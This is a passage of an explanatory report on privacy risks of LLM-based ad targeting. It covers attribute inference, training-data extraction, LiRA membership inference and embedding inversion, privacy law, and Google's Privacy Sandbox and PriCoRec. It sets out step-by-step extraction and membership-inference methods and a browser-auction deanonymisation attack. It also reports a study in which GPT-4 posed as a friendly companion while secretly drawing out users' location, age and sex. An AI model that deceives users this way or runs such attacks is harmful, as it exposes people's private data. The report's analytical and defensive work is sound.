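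Yan and colleagues reduced accuracy to below 5% on several open models by adding a string of text that makes the model refuse to answer. Their software finds the string by checking how likely the model is to begin a refusal, which requires access the team lacked for GPT-4o and Gemini. An attacker who guessed whenever the model refused would still be right about 13% to 16% of the time. A company could also delete the string.

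These defences suit public posts better than chatbot conversations. Someone complaining about traffic loses little by leaving out the name of the roundabout, but the tenant has to mention the late rent to get advice about an eviction.

### When the company that holds the text makes the inference

The researchers mostly consider an outsider who collects someone's writing. In advertising, the platform is the party most likely to make inferences, and because it already has the text, this is profiling rather than a leak. Even if a platform encrypts chats on their way to its servers, blocks trackers and keeps conversations from advertisers, its own model can still infer that a user is short of money.

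Redaction has the same limit. If a platform strips names from users' chats before giving them to researchers, the researchers learn less, though Zaman and Garimella's results suggest they can still recover a good deal. The platform still has the original chats and the accounts they belong to.

Rules that stop a model from memorising personal information don't prevent profiling either. Du and colleagues distinguish leaks of training data from the use of a capable model to profile people, which works even if the model was never trained on anything those people wrote.

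A company can also have its chatbot ask questions that draw out personal details. Staab and colleagues simulated this by telling GPT-4 to act as a friendly companion while secretly trying to learn where the user lived and the user's age and sex. Other copies of GPT-4 played 20 invented users and had instructions not to reveal these facts. Over 224 conversations, the companion's first guesses were right 59% of the time. The experiment shows that a company could build such a chatbot, but it doesn't show that any advertising service has done so.

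What restrains the platform is therefore the law and its own policy, such as OpenAI's promise not to draw inferences from sensitive data.

### How the law treats inferred data

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person, which includes an inferred income attached to someone's account. But *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), by the legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, argues that people have far less control over such inferences than over the data a company collects from them. The paper proposes that companies should have to justify high-risk inferences in advance, including by showing that their methods are reliable, which a system that never recognises anyone over 45 would struggle to do. It also proposes that people should be able to challenge the results.

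The Council of Europe's *Draft Guidelines on Privacy and Data Protection* (2026) would take a similar approach. They interpret Convention 108+, an updated data protection treaty, for systems that use LLMs. They would apply the treaty's accuracy principle to inferences as well as stored data, and they warn that ordinary data can act as a proxy for health, religion or politics.

The EU's Digital Services Act goes further for advertising. Article 26 bans online platforms from targeting ads through profiling that uses special categories of data, the GDPR's term for information about health, religion, political opinions, ethnic origin, sexual orientation and a few other matters. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that data can belong to these categories even if it reveals such information only indirectly. On that reading, a platform that inferred a person's religion from their searches and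 used it to choose ads would break the ban, even if the person had never stated it.

The ban has gaps that matter for the tenant. Income and financial distress aren't special categories, so Article 26 would not prevent a platform from showing loan ads to people it had profiled as short of money. The article also applies only to online platforms, which the Act defines as services that store information for users and spread it to the public. A private conversation with a chatbot doesn't clearly fit that definition.

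Breaches would also be hard for regulators to detect, because a targeting system can treat Muslims differently without storing the label "Muslim" in anyone's profile. It can give people with similar religious searches similar embeddings and learn which ads they click.

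## What can a trained targeting model reveal about the people in its data?

The models in the previous section inferred facts from text they were given. When a company trains a model on people's histories, the model can also retain traces of individual records, which outsiders may be able to recover.

Companies usually fine-tune a general LLM, which means training it further on their own data. *GenRec* (2026) describes how Netflix does this for recommendations, turning each member's record into a short conversation. The first message contains the member's country, subscription plan and viewing history, with a task such as predicting what the member will play next. The reply is what the member actually did, and training makes that reply more probable. An ad company could do the same with the tenant's history in the first message and the click on the loan ad as the reply.

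Thousands of people buy football socks after football boots, so a model can predict those purchases by learning a general pattern. But if only one person in the data asked about eviction and then clicked an ad for a particular small lender, the model can predict that click with high confidence only by learning something about that person.

In *Memorization in LLM-Based Generative Recommendation*, Kim, Kumar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on purchase sequences from Amazon reviews. The fine-tuned model was more likely than a recommender that did not start from a pre-trained LLM to recommend items that had directly followed one of the user's purchases in somebody's training sequence. But the researchers counted the most common of these follow-on purchases, so their result mainly concerns habits that many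 buyers share. They did not test whether the model reveals one person's purchases.

### Extracting memorised text

Du and colleagues describe how researchers extracted large amounts of training text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, by prompting it repeatedly. Fine-tuned models are often easier to attack, because a company's dataset is much smaller and training usually passes over it several times.

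Someone who wants a particular person's details can proceed as follows:

1. Write the opening of a record that the training data probably contains, such as a name followed by "ID:".
2. Ask the model for the next token (a word or part of a word), add it to the opening, and ask again until the record is complete.
3. Judge whether the result is real. If the fine-tuned model gives it a much higher probability than the original model does, it probably came from the fine-tuning data.

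In *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility*, Segal, Elovici and Shabtai (2026) tested an attack of this kind without the comparison in the last step. They fine-tuned Meta's 7-billion-parameter model LLaMA2-7B on 3,000 made-up names, each paired with a ten-digit number, for 50 passes over the data. Given only a name, the model produced the entire number in 73% of cases. The researchers chose 50 passes to encourage memorisation, and a company training for accuracy would normally stop much sooner.

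The researchers also planted canaries, which are made-up secrets added to training data and looked for afterwards. Each canary consisted of three random words, and training lasted five passes over the data. Canaries that appeared once typically ranked among the most probable 1 in 17 million strings of their kind, so removing duplicates would not have hidden them. Those that appeared ten times ranked among the top 1 in 500 million.

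Companies often fine-tune with a cheaper method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Training leaves a large table of weights W unchanged and learns two thin tables, A and B, whose product it adds:

W′ = W + AB

If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the thin tables are 16 numbers wide, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. It seems plausible that training fewer numbers would reduce memorisation, and Wang and Li (2025) found evidence of this in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*. They tuned GPT-2 models of 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters on scientific papers for ten passes, then checked 1,000 texts generated by each model with plagiarism-detection software. When they updated every weight of the smallest model and each paper appeared 20 times, the rate of paraphrased copying passed 50%. With LoRA, copying stayed close to zero.

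Segal and colleagues got a very different result when they prompted for particular people's data. They tuned LLaMA2-7B on names and numbers with LoRA for 20 passes, and the model reproduced an average of 9.79 of the ten digits. Their LoRA matrices were four times as wide as Wang and Li's standard ones, which may explain part of the difference, since *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) reports that memorisation rises with width before levelling off. But Wang and Li also let their models generate text without prompting for any particular record, whereas someone curious about the tenant already knows the tenant's name and can put it in the prompt.

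### Working out who was in the data

Membership inference reveals whether someone was in the training data, which can be sensitive even though the attack recovers no text. If a lender fine-tunes a model on customers who missed payments, anyone in that data has missed a payment.

The standard strong method is the likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, which Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, explain and re-examine. The attacker already has the record and proceeds in four steps:

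1. Train many stand-in models on similar data, some with the record and some without it.
2. Ask each stand-in for p, the probability it gives to the record's true answer, and convert it to a score, φ = log(p / (1 − p)). These scores roughly follow a bell curve.
3. Fit one curve to the scores from models that had the record, and another to the scores from models that did not.
4. Get the real model's score and calculate how much better the "had it" curve explains that score than the other curve does.

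In the invented auction, the system predicted a 2.9% chance that the tenant would click on the loan ad, which is a score of −3.5. Suppose that stand-ins trained without the record of this click also average −3.5, stand-ins trained with it average −2.0 (a 12% chance), and both curves have a standard deviation of 0.5. If the real model gives 12%, its score is at the centre of the "had it" curve and three standard deviations from the centre of the other. The likelihood ratio is e^(3²/2), or about 90.

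The attacker must still combine that ratio with the share of candidates who were in the data. If that share is one in ten, the odds of 1 to 9 become 90 to 9, which gives a probability of about 91% that the tenant was in the data. If it is one in a hundred, the probability falls to 48%. For an ordinary click on an ad for a popular phone, the two curves would nearly coincide, and the attacker would learn almost nothing.

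Training hundreds of stand-in models takes a lot of computation. *LoRA-Leak* (Ran, He and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by comparing a LoRA-tuned model with the public model it came from. This works for an attacker who has the weights of both.

Researchers often summarise an attack by its AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the attack scores a randomly chosen member above a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

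| Study | Model | Training | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran and colleagues | Llama-2 7B with LoRA | 8,000–10,000 records, 3 passes | 0.72–0.78 |
| Ran and colleagues | Llama-2 7B with LoRA | Same data, 10 passes | Close to 1 |
| Li and colleagues | LLaMA3-3B recommender with LoRA | Histories of films, books, music or bookmarks | 0.60–0.99 |
| Hayes and colleagues | GPT-2-style models, 10 million to 1 billion parameters | From scratch on web text, 1 pass | 0.55–0.70 |

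Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models to run LiRA at this scale. When they trained a 44-million-parameter model with two passes over half the data instead of one pass over all of it, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744. This experiment combined a smaller dataset with repeated passes, both of which are normal in fine-tuning.

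The recommender result comes from *Membership Inference Attack Against Large Language Model-Based Recommendation Systems* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The models it tested answered "Yes" or "No" to whether a user would like an item, which is close to predicting a click. The attacker knew 5% of the training records and could see the model's output scores. The 0.99 result was for film preferences, and the same method did no better than guessing against GPT-2 on three of the four datasets. Recommenders can therefore reveal whether a record was in their training data, but the amount of leakage varies too much to support a general figure.

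### Why an average hides the people at risk

Suppose a platform fine-tunes a model on data from 1,000 people, and an attacker tests 10,000 people, including those 1,000, to infer whose data was used. Two attacks could have the same AUC of 0.525, barely better than chance. In the first, 50 members have unusual records that score far above everyone else's, and the other 950 look like non-members. In the second, every member scores slightly higher than they otherwise would.

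The attacker sets a strict threshold that wrongly flags only 0.1% of the 9,000 non-members:

| | 50 records stand out | All members score slightly higher |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.525 | 0.525 |
| Members flagged | 51 | 1.3 on average |
| Non-members flagged | 9 | 9 |
| Share of flagged people who were in the data | 85% | 13% |

The attack on unusual records flags 60 people and is right about 51 of them, while picking people at random would be right 10% of the time. Its AUC still makes it look almost useless, so researchers report the true-positive rate (the share of members the attack flags) at a very low false-positive rate (the share of non-members it flags by mistake). Ran and colleagues and Li and colleagues rely on averages such as AUC, so their results don't show how many people an attacker could name with confidence.

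The attacker also has to set the threshold without knowing who was in the data. Jebreel and Sánchez found that thresholds set on stand-in models often miss the intended false-positive rate. If the rate in the example were 1% instead of 0.1%, the attacker would flag 90 non-members and about 60 members, so only 40% of those flagged would be members. The set of flagged records also changed considerably when the researchers retrained the models, although the ranking of records was more stable. They tested networks much smaller than LLMs, using images and 197,324 shopping records, but the arithmetic applies to any model.

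### Turning embeddings back into text

Companies store embeddings of messages (lists of numbers that represent the text) so that they can search the messages quickly. Much of the text can be recovered from these embeddings, though a company may treat them as less sensitive than the messages.

To recover the text behind a stolen embedding, an attacker embeds many public sentences and trains a second model to turn those embeddings back into text. That model makes a first guess at the original message. The attacker embeds the guess, measures its distance from the stolen embedding, and has the model revise the guess, repeating until the two embeddings nearly match.

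In 2023 John Morris and colleagues at Cornell University introduced this approach and recovered 92% of 32-token passages word for word from one model's embeddings. "My rent is three weeks late. Can my landlord evict me?" is less than half that length. Exact recovery was much rarer for longer passages. The attacker must be able to run the embedding model, but many such models are public or available for a fee. In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues weakened this requirement with a method that translates an unknown model's embeddings into those of a known one, accurately enough to infer some facts about the text.

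A user's embedding is harder to turn back into words, because it condenses a history into numbers that predict clicks. It can still reveal what the history was about. In the invented auction, the tenant's embedding was (1.5, 1.0), the loan ad's was (1, 0) and the budgeting app's was (0, 1). Anyone with all three embeddings can calculate that the tenant leans more towards the loan than the budgeting app.

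### What raises and lowers the risk

A model is more likely to reveal details about people in its training data when the dataset is small, the model is trained on it repeatedly, or the details are rare. A model tuned on one lender's few thousand customers is therefore riskier than one trained once on a billion clicks.

Deduplication helps when a model copies text because it saw the same text many times. But someone who clicks on loan ads every week creates many different records that disclose the same fact, and software that removes identical records will keep them all.

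Ran and colleagues found that dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of a network during training, cut the AUC by up to 0.154 without much loss of quality. *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* (2025) reports that LoRA also helps, compared with updating every weight, in models of up to 70 billion parameters. But the ten-digit numbers show that LoRA isn't sufficient.

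Segal and colleagues propose training two models on separate halves of the data. For each possible next token, their system compares the token's probability relative to other tokens in the two models and uses the lower value. It also moves the probabilities of most tokens back towards those of the original model. A number that only one model memorised therefore mostly disappears from the output. The share of ten-digit numbers recovered in full fell from 73% to under 0.1%, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary text.

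This defence assumes that each secret is in only one half, so an ad company would need to keep all of a person's records in the same half. It also protects only against people who query the combined system, because someone holding the weights of both models could query each one separately. Training with differential privacy limits what even the weights can reveal, but it usually makes the model less accurate.

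### How much of this applies to ad systems?

Most of these attacks need more access than an advertiser or an ordinary user has.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Who could have it in an ad system |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Text written by the fine-tuned model | Any user, if the model writes ads or answers; otherwise insiders |
| Membership inference with scores | The person's record and the model's predicted probabilities | The platform; a partner or thief with the weights |
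| Embedding inversion | Stored embeddings and, usually, the embedding model | The platform; a storage supplier; a thief |

The platform learns little from attacking its own model, because it already has the data. The risk grows when the model reaches people who are not allowed to see that data, such as business partners, employees with limited access, or users whose phones download the model.

An outsider usually sees only the winning ad. Bids, budgets and eligibility rules also affect which ad wins, so a change in the ad shown may have nothing to do with the training data. To test whether the tenant's record was used, an attacker would have to imitate the tenant's history on another account and look for small differences in the ads, which these other factors could obscure. None of these teams tried this on a live ad system.

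*Membership Inference Attacks on In-Context Examples in LLM-based Recommender Systems* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing what an outsider could learn, because its attacker sees only the recommended items. The systems it tests put other users' histories into the LLM's prompt as examples. The attacker submits the victim's history, asks for ten recommendations and counts how many match those the victim received before. On one film dataset, a threshold of six to ten matches worked best for deciding that the victim's history was in the prompt. A second attack replaces some items in the history with unrelated ones. If the recommendations hardly change, the model is probably following an example in its prompt.

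Both attacks clearly beat guessing on models that included Llama 4 and GPT-OSS 120B. Telling the model not to reveal its examples, or having another model filter the output, reduced the attacks' success in some cases but did not reliably stop them. The attacker must already know the victim's history and earlier recommendations. An ad system would be exposed in this way only if it put other people's records in the prompt. The Pinterest system described earlier reads the user's own record.

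Outsiders could try to extract personal data from a fine-tuned model if they could read text it generates. For example, if a company trained its chatbot on users' chats, or let a model tuned on purchase histories write ads, anyone could try prompting it with a name. In the design by Xu and colleagues, advertisers submit their ads in advance, which prevents this kind of extraction through the ads themselves.

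### When does a trained model count as anonymous?

The GDPR covers personal data but not anonymous data, so a company has a strong interest in calling its model anonymous. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that LLMs do not store personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, took a stricter view that December. It held in Opinion 28/2024 that regulators cannot assume a model trained on personal data is anonymous and must assess each case.

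Under the Board's test, a model is anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant for any person whose data trained it:

- that someone could extract that person's data directly from the model, including by statistical methods
- that someone could obtain it by querying the model, whether on purpose or by accident

Regulators must consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify people in the training data. They can take into account who has access to the model, how the company selected its data and trained the model, and how well the model withstood attacks such as membership inference and extraction.

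The LLaMA2 model that reproduced ten-digit numbers would fail the test if the numbers belonged to real people. A click-prediction model that stays on the platform's servers has a stronger case for passing, because outsiders cannot read its scores. But a low average attack score would not be enough to pass, since the test applies to each person in the data, including the 50 whose records stand out.

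Even if a model passes, the GDPR still applies when the platform gives it the tenant's chats to choose an ad.

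## Does choosing ads on the device keep a profile private?

The GDPR limits what a platform may do with the tenant's chats, but the platform can still read them. On-device selection is meant to prevent this. Normally, a phone sends information about a person to a server and receives one ad. With on-device selection, the server sends many ads, and software on the phone or in the browser ranks them using a profile that stays on the device, then shows the top-ranked ad.

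Suppose the tenant's chatbot ran entirely on the phone. The server could send the phone the loan ad and the budgeting app's ad, with their embeddings and bids. The phone would compute the tenant's embedding from the two chats, predict the click rates and run the auction described earlier. The loan ad would still win, but the server would never receive either chat.

That result depends on the chatbot running on the phone. ChatGPT's replies come from OpenAI's servers, so OpenAI would receive the tenant's chats even if the phone chose the ads. On-device selection can hide a profile only from companies that don't already have the data used to build it.

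### What the phone still sends

The phone still has to request ads, and each request includes its internet address, the time and usually the page or app where the ad will go. If the phone requests a particular kind of ad, the shortlist it receives is also a clue to the person's interests. The platform needs to know which ad appeared so that it can bill the advertiser, and a click takes the person to the advertiser's site.

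As an invented example, suppose 5% of users are short of money, which is odds of 1 to 19. Each of these clues multiplies the odds by how many times more common it is among those users than among the rest.

| What leaves the phone | How much more common among people short of money | Chance that the tenant is short of money |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | | 5% |
| A request from a page about eviction | 4 times | 17% |
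| A request for finance ads only | 3 times | 39% |
| A report that the loan ad appeared | 5 times | 76% |
| A click on the loan ad | 2 times | 86% |

The calculation assumes the clues are independent, but real ones would not be. If the phone downloaded the same ads as every other phone, the request for finance ads would disappear and the final figure would fall to 68%. The other clues would remain, since the loan ad appeared because of what the tenant had written.

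### Adnostic, Privad and Brave

Researchers have tried to hide these clues since at least 2010, when Vincent Toubiana and colleagues proposed Adnostic, a browser extension that built a profile from the pages a person visited. The ad network sent about 20 ads with each page, and the browser showed the best match. The browser encrypted its choice so that the network could learn only how often each ad had appeared overall. The network could still see clicks, as it does with ordinary ads.

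Privad, which Saikat Guha, Bin Cheng and Paul Francis published in 2011, let a person's computer request a broad category of ads and then choose among them on the device. Its messages went through a go-between called a dealer, which knew who had sent each message but could not read it, and which hid the sender's identity from the ad network. The network might learn that somebody had clicked on a loan ad, but not that it was the tenant. This works only if the dealer and the network don't share their records. Even then, the lender sees the tenant's internet address when the tenant visits its site.

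The browser company Brave has a commercial product that selects ads on the device. *PrivateFetch* (2021) reports that Brave had to send entire ad catalogues to users, which used a huge amount of bandwidth. When a device downloads every ad, the download doesn't reveal which ads suit its user, but this is practical only for a small catalogue. Meta's retrieval system can start from tens of millions of ads, far too many to send to a phone.

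### Google's Privacy Sandbox

The largest attempt to choose ads on the device was Google's Privacy Sandbox, which began in August 2019. Google wanted to replace third-party cookies, the identifiers that let an ad company recognise the same browser on many websites. *The Rise and Fall of Google's Privacy Sandbox* (Grib, Verna and colleagues, 2026) describes the plan as moving profiling, ad selection and reporting from companies' servers into the browser.

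Topics, one part of the Privacy Sandbox, built the profile on the device, but the ad company chose the ad. Beugin and McDaniel (2025), in *The Need for a (Research) Sandstorm through the Privacy Sandbox*, explain how it worked. Each week, Chrome matched the websites a person had visited to interests from a list of 469 and saved the top five. When an advertiser's code requested a person's topics, Chrome returned up to three, one for each of the previous three weeks. Each was picked at random, 95% of the time from that week's top five and otherwise from the whole list. Because Chrome classified websites by their names and not by the text on them, the tenant's question about rent would have counted only as a visit to the chatbot's site.

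The random topics gave people very little of the plausible deniability that Google claimed for them. Suppose 1% of users have a finance topic in their top five. Chrome returns it for 19% of them and, through random picks, for about 0.01% of everyone else. An advertiser that receives the topic can therefore be about 95% sure that it is in the user's top five. If only 0.1% of users have the topic in their top five, the advertiser can be 64% sure.

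A set of topics can also work as a fingerprint. Beugin and McDaniel (2024), in *A Public and Reproducible Assessment of the Topics API on Real Data*, simulated Topics on the browsing histories of 1,207 people in Germany. In any given week, at least 93% had a unique set of top five topics, and about half kept three or more of those topics the following week. They then modelled two advertisers on different websites who pooled their records and matched each visitor on one site to the person on the other with the most similar topics.

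| Weeks of observation | People correctly matched, average of ten runs | Share of the 1,207 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.3 | 2% |
| 2 | 36.7 | 3% |
| 3 | 50.4 | 4% |

A random guess would be right 0.08% of the time. The simulation favoured the advertisers by ignoring Chrome's rule that an advertiser could receive a real topic only if its code had been on a site about that topic that the person had visited. The data came from a small group of desktop users in October 2018. In a pool of millions, many more people would have similar topics, so the match rate would probably be lower unless the advertisers first narrowed the pool with other clues such as location.

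Google ran its own test on a far larger group, simulating up to eight weeks of Topics for 10 million users (Carey, Dick and colleagues, 2023, *Measuring Re-identification Risk*). Outsiders cannot repeat the test because it used browsing data that Google keeps private. Beugin and McDaniel also object that Google's analysis treated a person's topics in different weeks as independent, although people's interests persist.

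Researchers disagreed about how much the attack mattered. Nikhil Jha and colleagues, who tested it on 268 people, considered it impractical because it would take several weeks. In *Interest-disclosing Mechanisms for Advertising are Privacy-Exposing (not Preserving)* (2023), Beugin and McDaniel reply that any such attack conflicts with Google's stated goals. Google had promised to make it "difficult to reidentify significant numbers of users", and it is debatable whether 4% breaks that promise. But third-party cookies identify a browser almost every time, so Topics would have been a large improvement if it had replaced them.

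### An auction inside the browser

Protected Audience, another part of the Sandbox, came closer to full on-device selection. It handled retargeting, showing people ads for things they had looked at earlier. When the tenant visited the lender's website, the lender could add the tenant's browser to an "interest group", which Chrome stored for up to 30 days. When the tenant later opened a news site, Chrome ran an auction among its stored groups and showed the winning ad. Google intended to keep the lender from learning which site the tenant was reading.

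Long and Evans (2024), in *Evaluating Google's Protected Audience Protocol*, found a way to use auction reports to learn that a person visited a particular site. Suppose one company runs both the lender's site, where the tenant has an account, and an anonymous forum about eviction. The lender's site puts the tenant's browser in a group of its own. When the tenant opens the forum, the forum holds an auction that only this group can win, and Chrome sends the lender an encrypted report within the hour. The lender doesn't need to decrypt the report, because its arrival shows that the tenant visited the forum.

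Google planned to block groups with fewer than 50 people, but Long and Evans describe a way around the check. They calculate that a company controlling 15 bidders could pick out one forum visitor from a million candidates with high confidence, and that 200 bidders would be enough for mass surveillance. Google required bidders to enrol, but they had to provide little more than basic business details. The attack would work even if the browser and servers worked as intended. Long and Evans analysed Google's planned design, parts of which had not yet been built, and did not use the attack on real Chrome users.

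The Sandbox also included On-Device Personalization, an Android system that ran companies' personalisation code in an isolated part of the phone.

### Why Google retired the Sandbox

In October 2025 Google retired Topics, Protected Audience, On-Device Personalization and most of its other Privacy Sandbox technologies. Chavez (2025), in *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies*, attributes the decision to feedback about the tools' expected value and to their low adoption.

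Adoption was low largely because companies didn't need the new tools. Beugin, Barford and McDaniel (2026) report in *Longitudinal Adoption and Deprecation of the Privacy Sandbox Web APIs* that Google promised in January 2020 to remove third-party cookies within two years, postponed the date several times, and abandoned the plan in 2024. Use of the Sandbox had peaked by the third quarter of that year. Once Google confirmed that cookies would stay, interest in Protected Audience collapsed. Jensen (2025), a Chrome engineer, reports in *Intent to Deprecate and Remove* that requests to add browsers to interest groups fell almost a hundredfold and that virtually none of the remaining auctions had a winner.

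The tools also performed badly in trials. PPC Land's *cma reveals significant revenue decline in privacy sandbox testing results* reports the UK competition regulator's finding that publishers earned about 30% less per impression without third-party cookies, even with the Sandbox available. Boston University's *Should You Accept Internet Cookies?* describes a field experiment whose researchers partly attribute the Sandbox's poor performance to limited adoption and slower-loading ads. Adoption would presumably have been higher if Google had removed cookies, so the trials don't show how much publishers could earn from on-device selection.

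Topics has taken longer to disappear. It still ran on 4.9% of page loads in June 2026, down from about 13% the previous November, according to Xiao's notice to Chrome developers, also titled *Intent to Deprecate and Remove* (2025). Xiao proposed replacing the Topics code with an empty stand-in from Chrome 152. Google's release notes for September's version, *Chrome 153* (2026), list Protected Audience under deprecations and removals.

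Nothing has replaced the Sandbox for choosing ads. Grib and colleagues visited the 10,000 most popular websites every week for six months and found that 75% still used ordinary third-party cookies. Google is keeping a few of the Sandbox's other tools, including cookies that work on only one site and a system for signing in. Companies including Google, Mozilla and Meta are editing W3C's *Attribution Level 1* (2026), a draft standard for measuring which ads lead to purchases. It would give advertisers combined statistics, but it doesn't choose ads.

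### PriCoRec splits the work between cloud and phone

More recent research keeps only some of the profile on the phone. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *PriCoRec*, a paper from University College Dublin and Huawei, leave most of the work in the cloud and save the person's sensitive attributes for the last step:

1. A retrieval model in the cloud selects 1,000 ads.
2. A second cloud model scores them without the sensitive attributes and sends the best 100 to the phone, with each ad's features and score.
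3. A small model on the phone combines these with attributes such as age and gender and ranks the 100 ads.

Both ranking models are product-based neural networks, which multiply the embeddings of different features to find useful combinations. The cloud model uses embeddings of 32 numbers and the phone's model uses embeddings of 4. The phone uses the cloud model's score, so it does not have to repeat the larger model's work.

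Since the cloud doesn't know the person's age or gender, it could fill the shortlist with 100 similar ads that all suit the wrong person. The researchers reduce this risk by adding a penalty for similarity during training:

total loss = ranking loss + λ × (−log det S)

S is a table of how similar each pair of ads is, from 0 to 1, det is its determinant, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For two ads with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s². The loan ad and the budgeting app from the invented auction have embeddings at right angles, so s = 0.5 and the penalty is 0.29 before multiplying by λ. For two nearly identical loan ads with s = 0.95, it would be 2.33.

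The researchers tested the system on three public datasets. Recall at 10 measures how often an item the person clicked is among the top ten.

| | OpenMCC | TaobaoAd | Ali-CCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 5.9 million | 1.1 million | 357,000 |
| Recorded interactions | 9.7 million | 23.3 million | 42.7 million |
| Features the cloud can use | 22 | 11 | 14 |
| Features only on the phone | 5 | 8 | 9 |
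| Clicked item reaches the phone's 100 | 50.41% | 68.29% | 47.72% |
| Recall at 10, best competing method | 11.37% | 17.38% | 20.97% |
| Recall at 10, PriCoRec | 13.87% | 21.74% | 24.10% |

PriCoRec beat all five competing methods on every reported measure. Most of the improvement came from ranking on the phone, since PriCoRec increased the share of clicked items that reached the phone by less than one percentage point on each dataset. The cloud remains the bottleneck because, on OpenMCC and Ali-CCP, about half of the clicked items never reached the phone, so private information could not help rank them.

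The competing methods split features between cloud and phone in the same way. Liu and colleagues leave a comparison with fully cloud-based ranking to future work, and they don't test the phone's model without the private attributes. Their results therefore show that PriCoRec ranks well under this restriction, but not how much the restriction lowers accuracy or how much the private attributes contribute.

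The extra step on the phone is fast. On TaobaoAd, the split system took 10.32 milliseconds (9.81 in the cloud and 0.51 on the phone), compared with 11.62 for a system running entirely in the cloud. On OpenMCC, the split system was slightly slower, at 5.08 against 4.86. These totals include only computing time, not the time needed to send 100 ads to a phone. The researchers don't name the device on which they timed the phone's model.

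Models for the phone ranged from 7.7 to 29.4 megabytes. The smallest model's top-ranked item was one the person had clicked in 4.51% of cases, compared with 7.51% for the largest. Each increase of about 7 megabytes added exactly one percentage point, which is oddly regular for measured results.

### Does PriCoRec hide the attributes?

The server doesn't receive the withheld attributes directly, but Liu and colleagues ran no attack to test whether it could infer them. They define the data kept on the phone as including detailed behaviour, age and gender, but for OpenMCC and TaobaoAd they let the cloud use people's behaviour and withheld only profile details such as gender and occupation. The behaviour history stayed on the phone only in Ali-CCP.

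A shopping history could reveal much of the profile that stays on the phone. In the study of Indian donors described earlier, an LLM guessed gender and religion well from search histories alone, though most of the donors were men. Shopping records might reveal more or less than searches. The researchers could have tested how much they reveal with their existing datasets, which contain both the private profile features and the behaviour that the cloud sees. They could have trained a model to predict gender from that behaviour, then compared its accuracy with always guessing the most common gender.

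In a working system, the cloud operator would also learn which of the 100 ads the phone showed, unless something like Privad's dealer hid this. If the phone used gender to choose between two ads that the cloud had scored equally, its choice would be evidence of the person's gender, and such evidence could add up over hundreds of ads. PriCoRec stops a server from reading a person's age in a database, but no one has shown that it stops the server from inferring it.

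### Can a phone run the language model too?

PriCoRec's models are tiny and don't use an LLM. To keep the tenant's chats private, the phone would also have to run the LLM that reads them, and recent work has made this more plausible. *As We May Search* (Zerhoudi, Mitrović and colleagues, 2026) notes that Chrome already includes a small LLM for summarising text and that Apple runs its own models on its devices. Such models typically have 1 to 4 billion parameters.

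In the team's experiments on ordinary laptops with 16 gigabytes of memory, a model with 7 billion parameters came within four points of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini at answering questions from a collection of passages. Searching with embeddings worked well for collections of up to 100,000 passages, so a device could plausibly search a modest ad catalogue in the same way. The researchers distinguish this from systems in which the device sends an embedding to a server for the search, which leaves the text open to the inversion attacks described earlier.

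A model that recommends items from a long history is harder to fit on a phone. *On-Device Large Language Models for Sequential Recommendation* (Xia, Yin and Culpepper, 2026) compresses a version of Meta's LLaMA-7B that predicts a shopper's next item. It replaces each large table of weights with two thinner ones, keeping the patterns that matter most for the model's output. For a table with 4,096 rows and columns, this cuts the number of weights from 16.8 million to 8.4 million. The smaller model put the right item in its top ten about as often as the original on two sets of Amazon reviews, and more often on the third (14.3% against 12.5%).

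Half of a 7-billion-parameter model takes up about 7 gigabytes if each number uses two bytes, hundreds of times the size of PriCoRec's phone model. Xia and colleagues ran their experiments on an Nvidia A40, a data-centre graphics card, so their accuracy results don't show how fast the model would run on a phone or how much battery it would use. A more realistic design for now would use a small LLM to turn chats into a list of interests and a much smaller model to rank the ads.

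Moving a model to the phone also makes membership inference easier, because every user would have the weights and could read the model's scores.

The company also has to train the model. Liu and colleagues used datasets that already combined people's private attributes with their clicks. A company that left people's ages and genders on their phones would have no such dataset, so it would have to find a way to train the model on the phones too.

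## Does training on the device keep personal data private?

Training on the phone could let a company learn from people's ages, clicks and chats without collecting that data. Feng and colleagues report a 0% probability of privacy leakage for an ad model trained on the user's device, compared with 5% for the same model trained in the cloud.

### A leakage rate of zero

The model uses BERT, an early language model from Google, to turn each ad's text into an embedding and predict whether a person will click. Feng and colleagues compared it with three simpler systems. Collaborative filtering recommends what similar people liked, content-based recommendation matches ads to a person's interests, and the third picks ads at random.

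| System | Uploads user data | Click-through rate | Conversion rate | "Leakage incidents" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | No | 15.5% | 4.2% | 0 |
| Collaborative filtering | Yes | 12.8% | 3.6% | 3 |
| Content-based | Yes | 13.1% | 3.8% | 2 |
| Random | Yes | 8.5% | 2.2% | 5 |

In a separate comparison, local BERT had a leakage probability of 0% and a privacy score of 10. Cloud BERT had a leakage probability of 5% and a privacy score of 7, and a cloud version of the content-based system had 6% and 7.

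None of these figures comes from an attack. Feng and colleagues don't say who might obtain the data, what that person could see, or what counts as an incident, so 5% could mean one user in 20, one attempt in 20 or something else. They mention encryption but don't name the scheme or say who holds the keys.

The random recommender's result is the hardest to explain. It had the most incidents, even though a system that picks ads at random needs no personal data and so should have nothing to leak. The researchers marked it as uploading user data, which could explain the incidents only if it collected data it never used.

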